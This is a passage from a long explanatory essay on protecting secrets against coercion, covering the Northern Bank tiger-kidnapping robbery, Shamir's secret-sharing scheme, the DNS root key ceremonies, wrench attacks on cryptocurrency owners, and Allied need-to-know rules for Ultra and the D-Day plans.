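- At 10.15 pm the men guarding Ward's family left, with orders that nobody should call the police before eleven.

McMullan had gone to Ward's house expecting to find his wife there, but the gang had left her in a forest park and burned her car. Three weeks later, Northern Ireland Secretary Paul Murphy told Parliament that she had struggled through snow in the dark to find help and had suffered from hypothermia (Murphy, 2005, *Statement by Paul Murphy on the Northern Bank robbery*).

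The robbers took about £26.5 million. They did not need to guard either man in the bank, because the threat to the hostages kept both obedient. Ward even walked out into the street alone and came back.

The bank had given its employees a helpline number. According to the prosecution, McMullan suggested calling it on Monday morning and Ward strongly resisted. Prosecutors treated this as suspicious, but Ward's parents were hostages, so he had an obvious reason not to want the call made. The episode also suggests a weakness in the model, which treats each holder's decision as separate. Either man's refusal would have endangered both families, so having a second holder may have made refusal *less* likely.

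### What the prosecutions established

The Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, concluded that the Provisional IRA had planned and carried out the robbery. The IRA denied it. The Commission stressed that it was not a criminal court. The criminal cases established much less, and prosecutors dropped charges against two men for lack of evidence (SecurityInfoWatch, *Charges Dropped Against Men in 2004 Northern Bank Heist*, 2007).

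The case against Ward depended heavily on the staff rota. Prosecutors said he had changed it late on the Friday to put himself on duty with McMullan. A month into the trial, it emerged that other people could also have known who held the keys. The prosecution offered no further evidence, and the judge found Ward not guilty, as The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* reports. A financial adviser in County Cork pleaded guilty to money laundering in 2014, but as of 2023 no court had held anyone directly responsible for the robbery.

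### Tiger kidnapping

In a *tiger kidnapping*, criminals take hostages to force someone else to commit a crime. The name comes from the way a tiger stalks its prey, since the gang usually watches the victim first. The victim is often an employee with a key or a code, and the hostage is often a relative. Italy's law against ransom, which freezes the family's assets, would do little to prevent this because the gang wants the employer's money.

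Tiger kidnappings are hard to count from ordinary crime statistics because prosecutors charge them as other offences. McCloskey (2010), in the Belfast Crown Court judgment *The Queen v Michael Patrick Clarke and Stephen Paul McStravick*, applied the term to a case with one count of robbery, three of false imprisonment and two of kidnapping.

The Independent Monitoring Commission blamed the Provisional IRA for two other robberies with abductions in the autumn of 2004, one at a shop in Strabane on 26 September and one of about £2 million worth of cigarettes from a delivery vehicle in Belfast on 2 October. Including the Northern Bank robbery, that makes three in less than three months. This count gives only a rough idea of how common the crime was, because it leaves out other gangs and the Commission does not explain whether the earlier robbers used their hostages to make an employee act.

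The Northern Bank's best-documented response was to announce that it would withdraw the banknotes it printed and issue new ones in a different design and colour. Murphy expected this to reduce the value of the haul substantially. The Independent had already reported that the gang might have to dump £13 million in unused notes because the bank knew their serial numbers. Making stolen notes worthless deters a gang only if it expects this in advance. The withdrawal also came too late to help the two families, and a bank that doesn't issue its own notes cannot do the same.

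Banks also had procedures for staff to follow. In February 2009 a gang in Dublin held a junior Bank of Ireland employee's girlfriend and two other people hostage, and made him take €7.6 million from a cash centre. Ireland's justice minister criticised the bank for not following established protocols. If a protocol requires staff to raise the alarm while the hostages are still captive, the bank is relying on an employee to defy the gang and risk the hostages' lives.

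### The cost of a second household

Splitting the keys made the Belfast robbery harder, and few gangs could have organised it. The robbers, who numbered up to twenty according to The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in #26.5m Northern Bank robbery*, had to take over a second house, guard it for about a day and bring the two key holders together. But the vaults were unusually full in the week before Christmas, which gave a gang that could manage all this plenty of reason to try. Divided equally among twenty people, £26.5 million comes to more than £1.3 million each, or £675,000 without the £13 million in traceable notes.

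Because there were two key holders, the gang took more staff and relatives hostage. It seized seven people in their homes: Ward and four others in Poleglass, and the McMullans. If McMullan had had sole access, the gang would have needed to seize only two people, so splitting the keys would have to prevent more than 70 per cent of such robberies to reduce the number of hostages. If Ward had had sole access, the gang would have needed to seize five, and preventing 30 per cent would have been enough. One robbery is not enough to show whether split keys prevent either share, because there is no record of the gangs that give up on a double lock.

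The harm also lasted well beyond Monday night. Police arrested Ward almost a year later, and by his eighth day in custody he had been held without charge longer than any other suspect in Northern Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Bank employee release refused*. The bank dismissed him. McMullan spent six days in the witness box, which The Irish Times' *Northern Bank trial witnesses deserve gratitude* describes as gruelling. The Commission counted other bank employees as secondary victims because they now feared the same might happen to them.

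Sargent had recommended two holders partly because neither could steal alone. That remains a good reason for a bank to split its keys, whether or not doing so makes staff safer. But when both holders open the vault together, the same reasoning may lead the police to ask whether one of them was complicit. At the trial, prosecutors thought it surprising that Ward had gone out that afternoon to collect a Christmas present.

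### Keeping the second holder out of reach

The bank could have made it harder for the gang to learn who held the second key. McMullan, who held the other, insisted that he did not know Ward would be his counterpart until the gang brought Ward to the house, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seized banker denies knowing keyholder rota*. By his account, the robbers knew more about the shift than he did. A need-to-know rule, under which people receive only the information their task requires, might have kept the rota from whoever told the gang. Ward's trial collapsed partly because others could have known who held the keys, so the bank may not have guarded the rota closely enough.

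It would be safer still if nobody knew the second key holder in advance. Schelling's employers assigned watchmen in random pairs for much the same reason. If the bank had drawn the supervisor's name from ten people on the day, a gang that seized one of them the night before would have had a one in ten chance of choosing correctly. To be certain, the gang would have had to hold all ten households. The bank would need to make it known that it drew names, but keep the result secret. The timing would also matter, because a draw at noon would have left the gang seven hours before the van arrived, which might have been long enough to find the right family.

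Distance between the key holders would have helped only if the second holder had stayed away from the vault. Burglars in 1868 had to bring two people to a bank in the middle of the night, but in Belfast both men were already scheduled to work there. If they had lived 100 miles apart instead of 20, the gang would have had to travel further on Sunday, but both men would still have gone to work on Monday. Someone who released the lock remotely from another city would have been much harder to seize and could have called the police without the gang seeing. But McMullan could have telephoned that person and begged them to save his wife, so the remote holder would still have had to be willing to refuse.

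A time lock would have removed that choice for part of the day. If one had shut the vault at six, Ward could not have filled his holdall there at 6.19, nor could the two men have loaded the van an hour later. The gang would have had to remove the money earlier, when more staff might have been there to notice. The bank would have lost evening work in the vault, and the gang might still have tried an afternoon robbery. But if the gang had known about the lock beforehand, holding two families overnight would have gained them only a chance to empty the vault during working hours.

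## Secret sharing: Shamir's scheme, the internet's root key and attacks on Bitcoin owners

A bank can split access to its vault by fitting a second lock, but splitting a password requires another method. The obvious one, giving each of two holders half the password, is much weaker than it looks because someone with one half can often guess the other.

A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities, and a computer trying a million a second needs more than two days to go through them all. Someone who already has the first four letters has only 456,976 left to try, which would take the same computer half a second. The four-number combination dials of the 1860s had the same weakness, because anyone with two of the numbers could try every remaining setting in a week, at one a minute.

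LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* explains that an insecure scheme gives an attacker more information with each share, while a secure one reveals nothing until the attacker has enough shares to recover the whole secret. Cutting a password in half is insecure in this sense, so a coercer who gets one half may be able to guess the rest without the other holder. It also makes the password easier to lose, because if the halves are long enough to resist guessing, losing either one means losing the password.

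Locks and keys can do better, but they become impractical with more than a few people. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, quotes a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. Each group of five needs its own lock, which none of them can open but any other scientist can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

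### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used school algebra instead of locks. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. If the secret is the height of a line at x = 0, and two people each know a different point elsewhere on the line, they can work out the secret together but not alone.

Suppose the secret is 7. The person dividing it, known as the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The dealer works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by 11. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 10, 13 and 16, which leave remainders of 10, 2 and 5. The three shares are therefore (1,10), (2,2) and (3,5).

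The holders of the first and third shares can recover the secret like this:

1. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5. Modulo 11, that is the same as 6.
2. This change took two steps, so the slope is the number that gives 6 when doubled, which is 3.
3. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 takes 3 away from 10, leaving 7.

The first holder alone knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 10, modulo 11. Every possible secret has exactly one slope that fits:

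| Possible secret | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope that fits | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The dealer was equally likely to pick any of these slopes, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and the holder knows no more about the secret than someone without a share. This depends on the dealer choosing at random. If the dealer avoided a slope of 0 because it makes every share equal to the secret, the first holder could rule out 10 as the secret.

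The remainders also matter, because without them the second share would be (2,13), and its holder would know that 13 is the secret plus twice a whole number. The secret would then have to be odd, which rules out about half the possibilities. A real scheme also needs a prime much larger than 11, since a number from 0 to 10 is easy to guess.

The same method works for any *threshold*, the number of shares needed to recover the secret. For a threshold of k out of n holders, the dealer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients instead of one:

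f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret, and p is a prime larger than both s and n. The dealer chooses each coefficient at random from 0 to p − 1 and gives holder i the value f(i). Any k points determine the curve, and therefore s. With only k − 1 points, exactly one curve fits each possible secret, as in the table.

To recover s, the holders multiply each share's value by a weight and add the products. The weight for a share at xᵢ is the product of xⱼ/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over the other shares used. For the first and third shares above, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2, which are 7 and 5 modulo 11. The sum is 10 × 7 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11, so s is 7.

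Shamir recommends making n equal to 2k − 1, as in a scheme that needs three shares out of five. The owner can then lose two shares and still recover the secret, while thieves who copy two of the remaining three cannot recover it.

Someone who holds a single share cannot reveal the secret even under coercion, and the share is useless to the coercer unless he can get enough others. But once he has k − 1 shares, one short of the threshold, the next holder is as valuable to him as someone who knows the whole secret. Shamir therefore suggested that the dealer issue new shares from time to time, using a new curve with the same secret. Old shares do not combine with new ones, so a coercer needs k shares from the same issue.

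Shamir also shows how to give important people more shares. If a company needs three shares to sign a cheque, it can give the president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. This is convenient, but the president can then sign alone, and so is worth threatening for the same reason as a bank cashier.

A holder can also lie. If the third holder above gives his share as 6 instead of 5, the first and third shares produce a secret of 1. A coercer with only those two shares learns that someone lied when he tries 1 and it fails, but he cannot tell which holder it was and may hurt the honest one.

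### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the answer on the way. Signatures at each level of the system confirm the keys of the level below, and the root key signing key is at the top. Anyone able to misuse it could help forged answers pass the check.

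Public Technical Identifiers looks after this key as part of a set of functions known as IANA. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, and keeps copies of the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Normally, a group meets at one of the sites every three months to use the key.

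IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four different roles:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers give access to the signing device and to a set of safe deposit boxes.
3. At least three of the site's seven cryptographic officers open their boxes with metal keys and take out the credentials that activate the device.

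The officers then insert their credentials one at a time, and enough of them must stay until someone switches the device off. The officers are volunteers from outside the organisations that run the root. Each keeps only the metal key at home, while the credential stays in the box inside the facility. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the PIN for every smart card, 11223344, so an officer has no secret PIN to give up under torture.

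Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each keep a smart card. Any five of these cards can unlock the encrypted backups of the root key if all the signing devices fail. Both documents give the same thresholds, three of seven officers for ordinary use and five of seven share holders for recovery. The policy also forbids any one person or organisation from holding the whole recovery key, and requires each share holder to prove every year that they still have their share.

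IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists every holder by name and country code, without specifying whether the code means residence or nationality. The officers for the eastern site are listed under Australia, Sweden, Czechia, the United States, Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, and those for the western site under Tanzania, Germany, the Philippines, Sweden, Iceland, Brazil and Mauritius. Two share holders are listed under the United States, and the others under New Zealand, Czechia, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago.

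If the codes show where people live, a gang would have to operate in three countries to seize three officers for either site, and in at least four to seize five share holders. But for a ceremony the officers travel to the same building, as both key holders did in the Northern Bank robbery, and a gang that controlled the building could find them there with their keys.

The operator calculates that if 5 per cent of its trusted people were dishonest, the chance of finding a group able to misuse the key would be less than one in a million. The officers' threshold provides only part of that protection, because the chance that at least three of the seven were dishonest would be about 1 in 270. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others'. That may be reasonable for insider theft, but a coercer can choose the people he needs and threaten them all at once.

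### When key holders cannot attend

An ordinary ceremony needs only three of a site's seven officers. If fewer are available, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to postpone the ceremony if the existing signatures will last long enough. Otherwise, officers may send their metal keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging. As a last resort, staff drill the deposit boxes open and film the process.

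The operator needed this kind of flexibility twice in 2020. In February a safe would not open, although its lock accepted the combination. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Kühne, 2020) reports that drilling into it took about twenty hours over two days. Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling to the April ceremony. According to The Register (2020), the operator considered drilling the deposit boxes, but after the trouble in February it asked the officers to send their keys by post instead.

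Four of them passed their credentials to staff and watched remotely. Staff also signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so they could delay the next ceremony. Three officers' credentials are enough to activate the device, so the people in the building could have used the key without any outside holder present. The officers' distance from one another no longer protected the key, and the remaining safeguards were the staff's separate roles, the cameras and the people watching.

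The operator's ability to bypass the officers also gives them some protection. Kidnapping five officers would not stop the internet's root from being signed, because staff could drill open the boxes. The operator could also recover from the loss of three recovery cards. If the devices failed and too few share holders could be found, it would create a new root key and publish it.

That would be disruptive, because computers that check signatures must be updated to trust the new key. The operator normally allows plenty of time for this. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the current key appeared in the root in January 2025 and began signing 21 months later, on 11 October 2026. An emergency replacement would leave much less time, and computers without the new key could no longer verify answers. But the old key could be replaced, unlike the key to somebody's bitcoin.

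### Counting attacks on cryptocurrency owners

In practice, a bitcoin belongs to whoever can use its private key, a long secret number that authorises transfers. An owner who keeps the key at home can move a fortune in minutes, and can be forced to do so. Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that no bank stands between the attacker and the money. The industry calls these crimes "wrench attacks", after a webcomic in which an attacker gets past strong encryption by using a five-dollar wrench on the person who knows the password.

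CertiK, which sells security services to the cryptocurrency industry, compiles the most detailed public count of attacks on cryptocurrency owners. Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* records 72 attacks worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024. CertiK (2026) counts 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the same months of 2025. An earlier CertiK report gave 37 for those months of 2025, so the figures change as more cases come to light. CertiK includes only public cases that it considers verified, using police statements, court documents, press reports, victims' accounts and traces of the stolen money.

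Jameson Lopp, a co-founder of the Bitcoin custody firm Casa, keeps a separate log. It lists about 70 attacks for 2025, its highest total so far, according to The Block's *'A record year for wrench attacks'* (2026). Attacks in the log have risen roughly threefold since 2023, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The two totals for 2025 are close, but both depend heavily on which attacks become public, so they could be missing the same cases.

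French official figures suggest that these counts miss many attacks. Cryptoast's *Agressions liées aux cryptomonnaies* (2026) reports that the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, gave a total of 67 attacks in France in 2025. CertiK found 19 there.

| Count | All of 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK, worldwide | 72 | 39 (later figure) | 52 |
| CertiK, France | 19 | 10 | 33 |
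| French interior minister, France | 67 | 45 | 77 |

The French officials do not all seem to be counting the same thing. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Kidnappings Surge In France As 88 Suspects Hauled To Court* (2026) attributes the same total of 67 to the head of the organised-crime prosecutor's office, but describes all 67 cases as kidnappings. A Bulgarian news report, *Престъпниците си харесаха нови жертви* (2026), cites a French police intelligence unit's figure of about 30 kidnappings in 2025. The larger total probably includes home invasions and other assaults.

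CertiK's worldwide count rose by a third in 2026, entirely because of France, as its count for other countries fell from 29 to 19. Part of the French increase may also come from better coverage, because CertiK's count of French cases was 22 per cent of the minister's in the first half of 2025 and 43 per cent a year later. If it had stayed at 22 per cent, CertiK would have found about 17 French cases in 2026 and 36 cases worldwide, slightly fewer than the year before. France very likely did become more dangerous, since the minister's count rose by 71 per cent, but CertiK's figures are weak evidence of a worldwide increase.

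The amount stolen is even harder to count. CertiK puts the total for the first half of 2026 at $124.1 million, nearly twelve times the figure for a year earlier, but that total includes ransom demands that nobody paid and funds that the authorities froze. The risk to most owners remains small. Bitcoinist cites an estimate that France has 3.4 million cryptocurrency owners, which works out at one officially recorded attack per 50,000 owners in 2025. People known to be rich presumably face a much higher risk.

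### The kidnapping of David Balland

David Balland co-founded Ledger, a French company that makes hardware wallets, small devices that keep private keys away from the internet. In January 2025 a gang abducted him and his partner from their home in Méreau, in central France. According to CertiK, the kidnappers demanded €10 million in cryptocurrency. They cut off one of his fingers and sent a video to his business associates.

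The police search lasted 48 hours and involved 230 members of the GIGN, a specialist police unit. The GIGN officers freed Balland alive. His partner was found tied up in the boot of a car. Investigators arrested and charged ten people, and CertiK describes a network operating from Morocco.

A hardware wallet protects its owner against hackers but offers little protection against a gang in the house. CertiK reports that attackers beat victims until they unlock such devices. In this case, though, the kidnappers sent their demand to Balland's associates, so he could have been a useful hostage even if he had been unable to move any money himself, as long as the associates could pay. In the terms of the model from the first section, q and s belonged to the associates, while Balland and his partner suffered the harm.

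A company that wants to protect its founders from this kind of kidnapping therefore also has to limit what their colleagues can pay. If Ledger had been known to impose a three-day wait on payments of this size, police would have found Balland before any payment went through, and the gang would have had to plan for a longer and riskier captivity. Such a delay would deter some gangs, but others might hurt the hostage more to try to make someone find the money elsewhere.

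### Multi-signature wallets and delayed withdrawals

A *multi-signature wallet* requires several private keys to authorise a transfer. In a 2-of-3 wallet, any two of the three keys are enough. Shamir's scheme is similar, but its shares have to be brought together to rebuild the secret, so whoever controls the computer at that moment can take all of it. In a multi-signature wallet, each holder signs the transfer with a separate key, and the keys never have to be in one place.

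In March 2026, attackers broke into a couple's home in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris, and forced them to transfer about €900,000 in bitcoin. If the money had been in a 2-of-3 wallet with one key at home, one at a lawyer's office and one with a custody company, the couple could have supplied only one of the two required signatures. The wallet would not have protected them if husband and wife had each kept a key at home, because the attackers could have forced both to sign.

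CertiK therefore recommends having signers in different places. A relative who holds the second key may still give in if the victim phones and pleads, as a remote key holder at the Northern Bank might have. A custody company with a fixed rule is harder to persuade, especially if its staff cannot make exceptions. CertiK also suggests emergency code words, which let a victim warn the other signer while appearing to ask for a signature.

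A *delayed withdrawal* works like a time-delay lock. The owner can request a large transfer at any time, but the money moves only after a set wait. Owners can combine this with a daily spending limit or a list of approved addresses. The delay is most useful if someone outside the house sees the request and can freeze it, because otherwise the attackers can just wait.

How long attackers will wait depends on the crime. A gang in a suburban house risks a visit from a neighbour or a worried colleague, so a two-day delay should put off many home invaders. Kidnappers plan for a longer wait. In April 2026 a gang in Malaysia held a South Korean man for four days and demanded 10 million USDT, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar. His family reportedly paid 3 million. The authorities later froze and recovered 2.46 million of it, which would have been harder with a token that nobody could freeze.

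Suppose an owner has $1 million in cryptocurrency and keeps $20,000 of it in an ordinary wallet. Moving the rest requires a second signer and a delay. If four in five victims give in, a robber expects to gain $16,000 if he knows about the arrangement and $800,000 if he believes the owner can transfer everything. The owner loses at most $20,000 either way, but only a robber who knows about the arrangement has much reason not to attack.

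Banks could solve this problem by advertising their time locks, since everybody already knew that banks had money. A private owner who announces that her bitcoin needs three signatures also reveals that she has bitcoin worth protecting. CertiK sensibly advises owners to remove every public sign of their holdings, but this conflicts with Schelling's condition that the coercer must see the commitment. Multi-signature wallets may therefore protect private owners' money better than they protect the owners, at least until such wallets become so common that robbers expect them.

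### Hidden volumes and decoy wallets

Other tools leave the owner able to comply but are meant to hide that ability from the coercer. An encrypted volume is a file or disk that nobody can read without a password. Some programs let the owner place a second, hidden volume in the unused space of the first. One password opens the outer volume, which contains plausible files, and another opens the hidden one. Encrypted data look like the random filler in the unused space, so someone with only the first password cannot show that the hidden volume exists.

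CertiK recommends keeping a *decoy wallet* with a small but believable amount that the owner can surrender at once, while the main holdings stay elsewhere. A robber who believes he has everything may leave quickly. The decoy works like the cash a shop leaves in its till, except that the owner has to lie about having more.

The lie works only if the coercer doesn't already know the truth. In December 2025, attackers in Vienna tortured 21-year-old Danylo Kuzmin for the passwords to two specific wallets, according to CertiK. A decoy wallet would probably not have satisfied them, because they already knew which wallets they wanted. They killed him after taking about $200,000, so giving up the real passwords did not save him.

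Leaked records create a similar problem. French authorities alleged that a tax administration employee sold confidential information about cryptocurrency investors to criminals. Someone with a victim's tax return can tell that a wallet containing €5,000 holds only part of the victim's wealth.

A coercer without such records may still suspect a decoy because he knows that people use them. Getting one wallet leaves him as uncertain as before, since an owner with a second wallet and an owner with nothing else would both hand over one wallet and say that there was no more.

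The model from the first section shows what he might do next. Suppose, with invented figures, that three owners in ten have a hidden wallet worth 100. Each further round of threats costs the robber 5, and four in five owners who still have something to give will give it up in each round. The robber has just emptied the only wallet of a woman who has no other:

- He thinks the chance of a hidden wallet is 30 per cent, so another round is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 to him. He continues.
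- She reveals nothing. Most people with a hidden wallet would have given in, so the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Another round is still worth about 6, more than it costs, and he continues again.
- She still reveals nothing. The chance falls below 2 per cent, and another round is worth only about 1.3. He stops.

She goes through two more rounds of violence because *other* people use hidden wallets. If nobody did, the robber would have left with the first wallet. Each owner who relies on a decoy therefore makes things slightly worse for those who have nothing more to give, and so does advice to use decoys if robbers read it. The woman in Julian Assange's scenario, who has revealed every key, faces the same danger. This example assumes a fairly calm robber, and an angry one might not stop after two rounds.

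In October 2025 a gang lured Roman and Anna Novak to a supposed business meeting in the United Arab Emirates and tortured them, hoping to steal $500 million. CertiK says the gang killed them both when their wallets held less than expected, though the killers may also have wanted to leave no witnesses. Even if the couple had told the truth about their money, a gang expecting $500 million might not have believed them.

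Multi-signature wallets do somewhat better here, because a victim can show the robber a screen requesting a second signature. This is good evidence that she cannot empty that wallet alone, but it does not prove that she has no others. Some victims have no cryptocurrency at all. In April 2026, five people looking for a cryptocurrency investor apparently chose the wrong target when they attacked a home in Anglet, in south-western France. They took jewellery, computers and telephones.

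### The price of a high threshold

With a higher threshold, both a coercer and the owner have to reach more people. If too many keys or shares are lost to fire, death or forgetfulness, the secret can't be recovered. Bank staff can drill a vault and the root operator can issue a new key, but no one can reissue a lost bitcoin key or open a properly encrypted file without its password.

The following figures assume that each share has an independent 10 per cent chance of disappearing over some period, and that nobody replaces lost shares.

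| Shares needed | Losses the owner can survive | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0 | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | 41% |

Requiring every share is the least reliable choice. A 2-of-2 wallet has nearly twice the risk of loss of a single key, while a 2-of-3 wallet, which has one spare share, has less than a third of the single-key risk. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes both theft and accidental loss harder, but the owner then has to find five suitable holders and keep in touch with them. In practice, losses are rarely independent. For example, if only the owner knows who the holders are, the owner's death can make all five shares useless.

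Regular checks of the shares, like the root operator's yearly inventory, let the owner issue a new set while enough old shares remain. But the messages sent to all the holders for these checks could reveal who they are to a thief or a corrupt assistant.

A high threshold also makes it easier to deny the owner access to the secret. In a 5-of-7 scheme, an attacker needs five shares to use the secret but has to destroy or withhold only three to stop the owner from recovering it. If he withholds them, he could demand payment for their return. With Shamir's preferred n = 2k − 1, the two numbers are equal, so in a 3-of-5 scheme both attacks require three shares.

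## Wartime secrets: Ultra, the D-Day plans and officers who could not be captured

If a thief copies one of Shamir's shares, the dealer can issue a new set, but an officer who knows where an invasion will land cannot forget it when the enemy is about to capture him. Armies therefore have to decide in advance who learns a secret and how close to the enemy those people may go.

A *need-to-know* rule, which might have protected the Northern Bank's rota, limits people to the information their work requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A *compartment* is a body of information open only to people admitted to it by name. In the Second World War the Allies used both to protect the plans for the Normandy landings and Ultra, the intelligence they gained by reading enemy ciphers.

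### How officers gained access to Ultra

Ultra was useful only while the Germans trusted their ciphers. If they had learned that the British could read messages from their Enigma cipher machines, they could have changed their methods, and the Allies would have lost the intelligence on every front at once.

In May 1943 the British codebreaking organisation at Bletchley Park agreed to share this material with the US Army. The agreement, which the War Department (1943) approved in June, restricted the material to people who needed it "for the proper discharge of their duties". Only four people in an army or air force command normally qualified: the commander, his personal representative, and his senior intelligence and operations officers. They had to burn each message as soon as they had acted on it.

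The British security regulations attached to the agreement began by defining the material as the product of codebreaking and told the reader to burn that part. The remaining pages referred to an Ultra source without explaining what it was.

By March 1944 both countries had adopted common rules for Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. They appear in USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a study from the early 1950s by the American board for communications intelligence. An officer joined and left the compartment like this:

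1. He took up a post on the authorised list, such as chief of staff of an army. Rank alone was not enough, and a general commanding a corps, the next level down, normally did not qualify.
2. A senior officer explained the source to him. He read the regulations and signed a form saying that he understood the penalties for breaking them.
3. A Special Liaison Unit, a small team attached to the headquarters, brought him the messages, which arrived in ciphers that only the unit held. It also kept an up-to-date list of recipients and sent their names to London or Washington.
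4. When he left the post, he lost his access and signed an undertaking to that effect. His commander had to vouch personally for his successor.

Commanders could ask to add people, and at least two American headquarters, those of the Third Army and the Ninth Air Force, had recipients beyond the standard list. USCIB calls this a loophole. The extra recipients may also show that four or five people were too few to use the intelligence.

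### Orders and cover stories for everyone else

People outside the compartment still had to act on Ultra, so a commander could turn it into an ordinary order as long as an enemy who captured the order could not work out where the information came from. The order could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name an enemy ship. Before attacking a target that Ultra had revealed, the commander had to send a reconnaissance flight or patrol that could plausibly have found it.

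Staff briefing a bomber crew could mention only details that reconnaissance might have supplied. Aircrew were among the people most likely to be interrogated. Because of this rule, a pilot who was shot down and captured could tell the Germans only his target, which they already knew, and nothing about the codebreaking.

American submarine captains in the Pacific received the positions of Japanese ships but never the decoded messages. According to USCIB, the staff who sent the information disguised it and often mixed in American slang, and only one or two officers on each submarine saw it. In the Atlantic, the Navy presented positions of German submarines as estimates from radio direction-finding. The Germans concluded that the Allies had much better long-range detection equipment.

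Cover stories were harder to maintain with allies who had their own intelligence staffs. The First French Army fought under the American-led Sixth Army Group, which received Ultra but could not let the French suspect that Ultra existed. When a decoded message was urgent, the American Ultra officer and a colleague gave the French a roughly correct story put together from sources such as agents' reports and tactical reconnaissance. Otherwise the French saw only the army group's general estimates, which put the enemy facing them at about a quarter of French strength. The French thought the enemy was four times as strong as they were, and protested for about six months before they began to trust the American figures.

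Britain had earlier tried passing off its codebreaking as the work of secret agents. Brigadier Tiltman, later the senior British liaison officer for codebreaking in Washington, recalled that some readers of the resulting reports guessed the truth. They became a risk because nobody could hold them to rules they had never been shown. Less imaginative readers threw the reports away as the "product of untrustworthy scoundrels". A cover story that hides the source can therefore lead the people who need the information to ignore it.

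### Keeping Ultra's recipients away from capture

The 1943 regulations warned that a single word from a prisoner of war might lead the enemy to suspect the source. The rules of March 1944 called it "highly undesirable" to transfer officers with an intimate knowledge of Ultra to posts "which might involve capture by the enemy". Commanders also had to keep Special Liaison Units away from places where capture was likely. Mailbags could not be sent on air routes where a forced landing might put them in enemy or neutral territory.

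The rule for officers was weaker than the rule for liaison units, since "highly undesirable" is not a ban. A ban would have kept every officer who had handled Ultra out of many combat posts until the end of the war, and armies needed experienced staff near the front. The codebreakers were easier to keep at home. Under the agreement the War Department had approved, Americans who solved German ciphers in Britain could transfer only for very urgent reasons.

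The stated reason for these limits in the regulations was to protect the source, but the limits also kept some officers out of prison camps. Secrecy also protected prisoners, because German interrogators who did not suspect that Ultra existed had no reason to torture a prisoner for it, even one who knew about it. In the model from the first section, q was close to zero for this secret. The interrogators could still torture him for something else, and he might then reveal Ultra without being asked.

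### The BIGOT list and Exercise Tiger

The Germans did not know about Ultra, but they knew that an invasion of France was coming, so the Allies could hide only where and when it would happen. Documents that revealed the place or date carried the code word BIGOT, and only people on the BIGOT list could see them. Staff called these people "bigoted", and an officer would ask whether a colleague was bigoted before talking freely to him. According to a well-known story, an officer aboard the American headquarters ship *Ancon* kept King George VI out of a room full of plans because nobody had told the officer that the king was on the list.

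Soldiers outside the list knew they were training for a landing and practised on English beaches that resembled the French ones. They did not learn which beaches they would attack until the last days before the invasion, after guards had sealed their camps. The secret had to last only until the landings began on 6 June 1944, so the planners could safely tell almost everyone just before they sailed.

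On the night of 27 April, German torpedo boats attacked a convoy off the southern coast of England that was taking part in Exercise Tiger, a rehearsal for the D-Day landings. They sank two tank landing ships, and hundreds of men died from blast, burns, drowning or cold (Bisno, 2019, *Exercise Tiger*). A memorial plaque gives the number of dead as 749 (Los Angeles Times, 1995), and many of the bodies were never found.

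Postwar accounts generally say that ten of the missing officers were on the BIGOT list. The German boats had come close enough to pick up survivors, and a single captured officer from the list could have revealed the landing beaches more than five weeks before the invasion. The Allies could not tell whether a missing officer had drowned or was under interrogation, so they had to look for the bodies. They are said to have found all ten, which would mean that none of these officers had been captured.

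Some versions add that Allied commanders nearly cancelled the invasion. This deserves more doubt than the rest of the story, because asking what to do if the Germans had a prisoner doesn't mean commanders were close to calling off the landings. They might also have learned from Ultra or reconnaissance flights if a captured officer had talked, since the Germans would probably have reinforced the beaches he named.

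A rule like the one for Ultra would have kept these ten officers ashore. But the rehearsal would have been of little use without the people who would direct the real landing, and it took place close to England. The Allies could have put fewer BIGOT officers on each ship, or sent some who knew their own unit's beach but not the whole plan. Even from the location of one beach, though, the Germans would have learned to expect a landing in Normandy.

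### Captain Cromwell aboard the Sculpin

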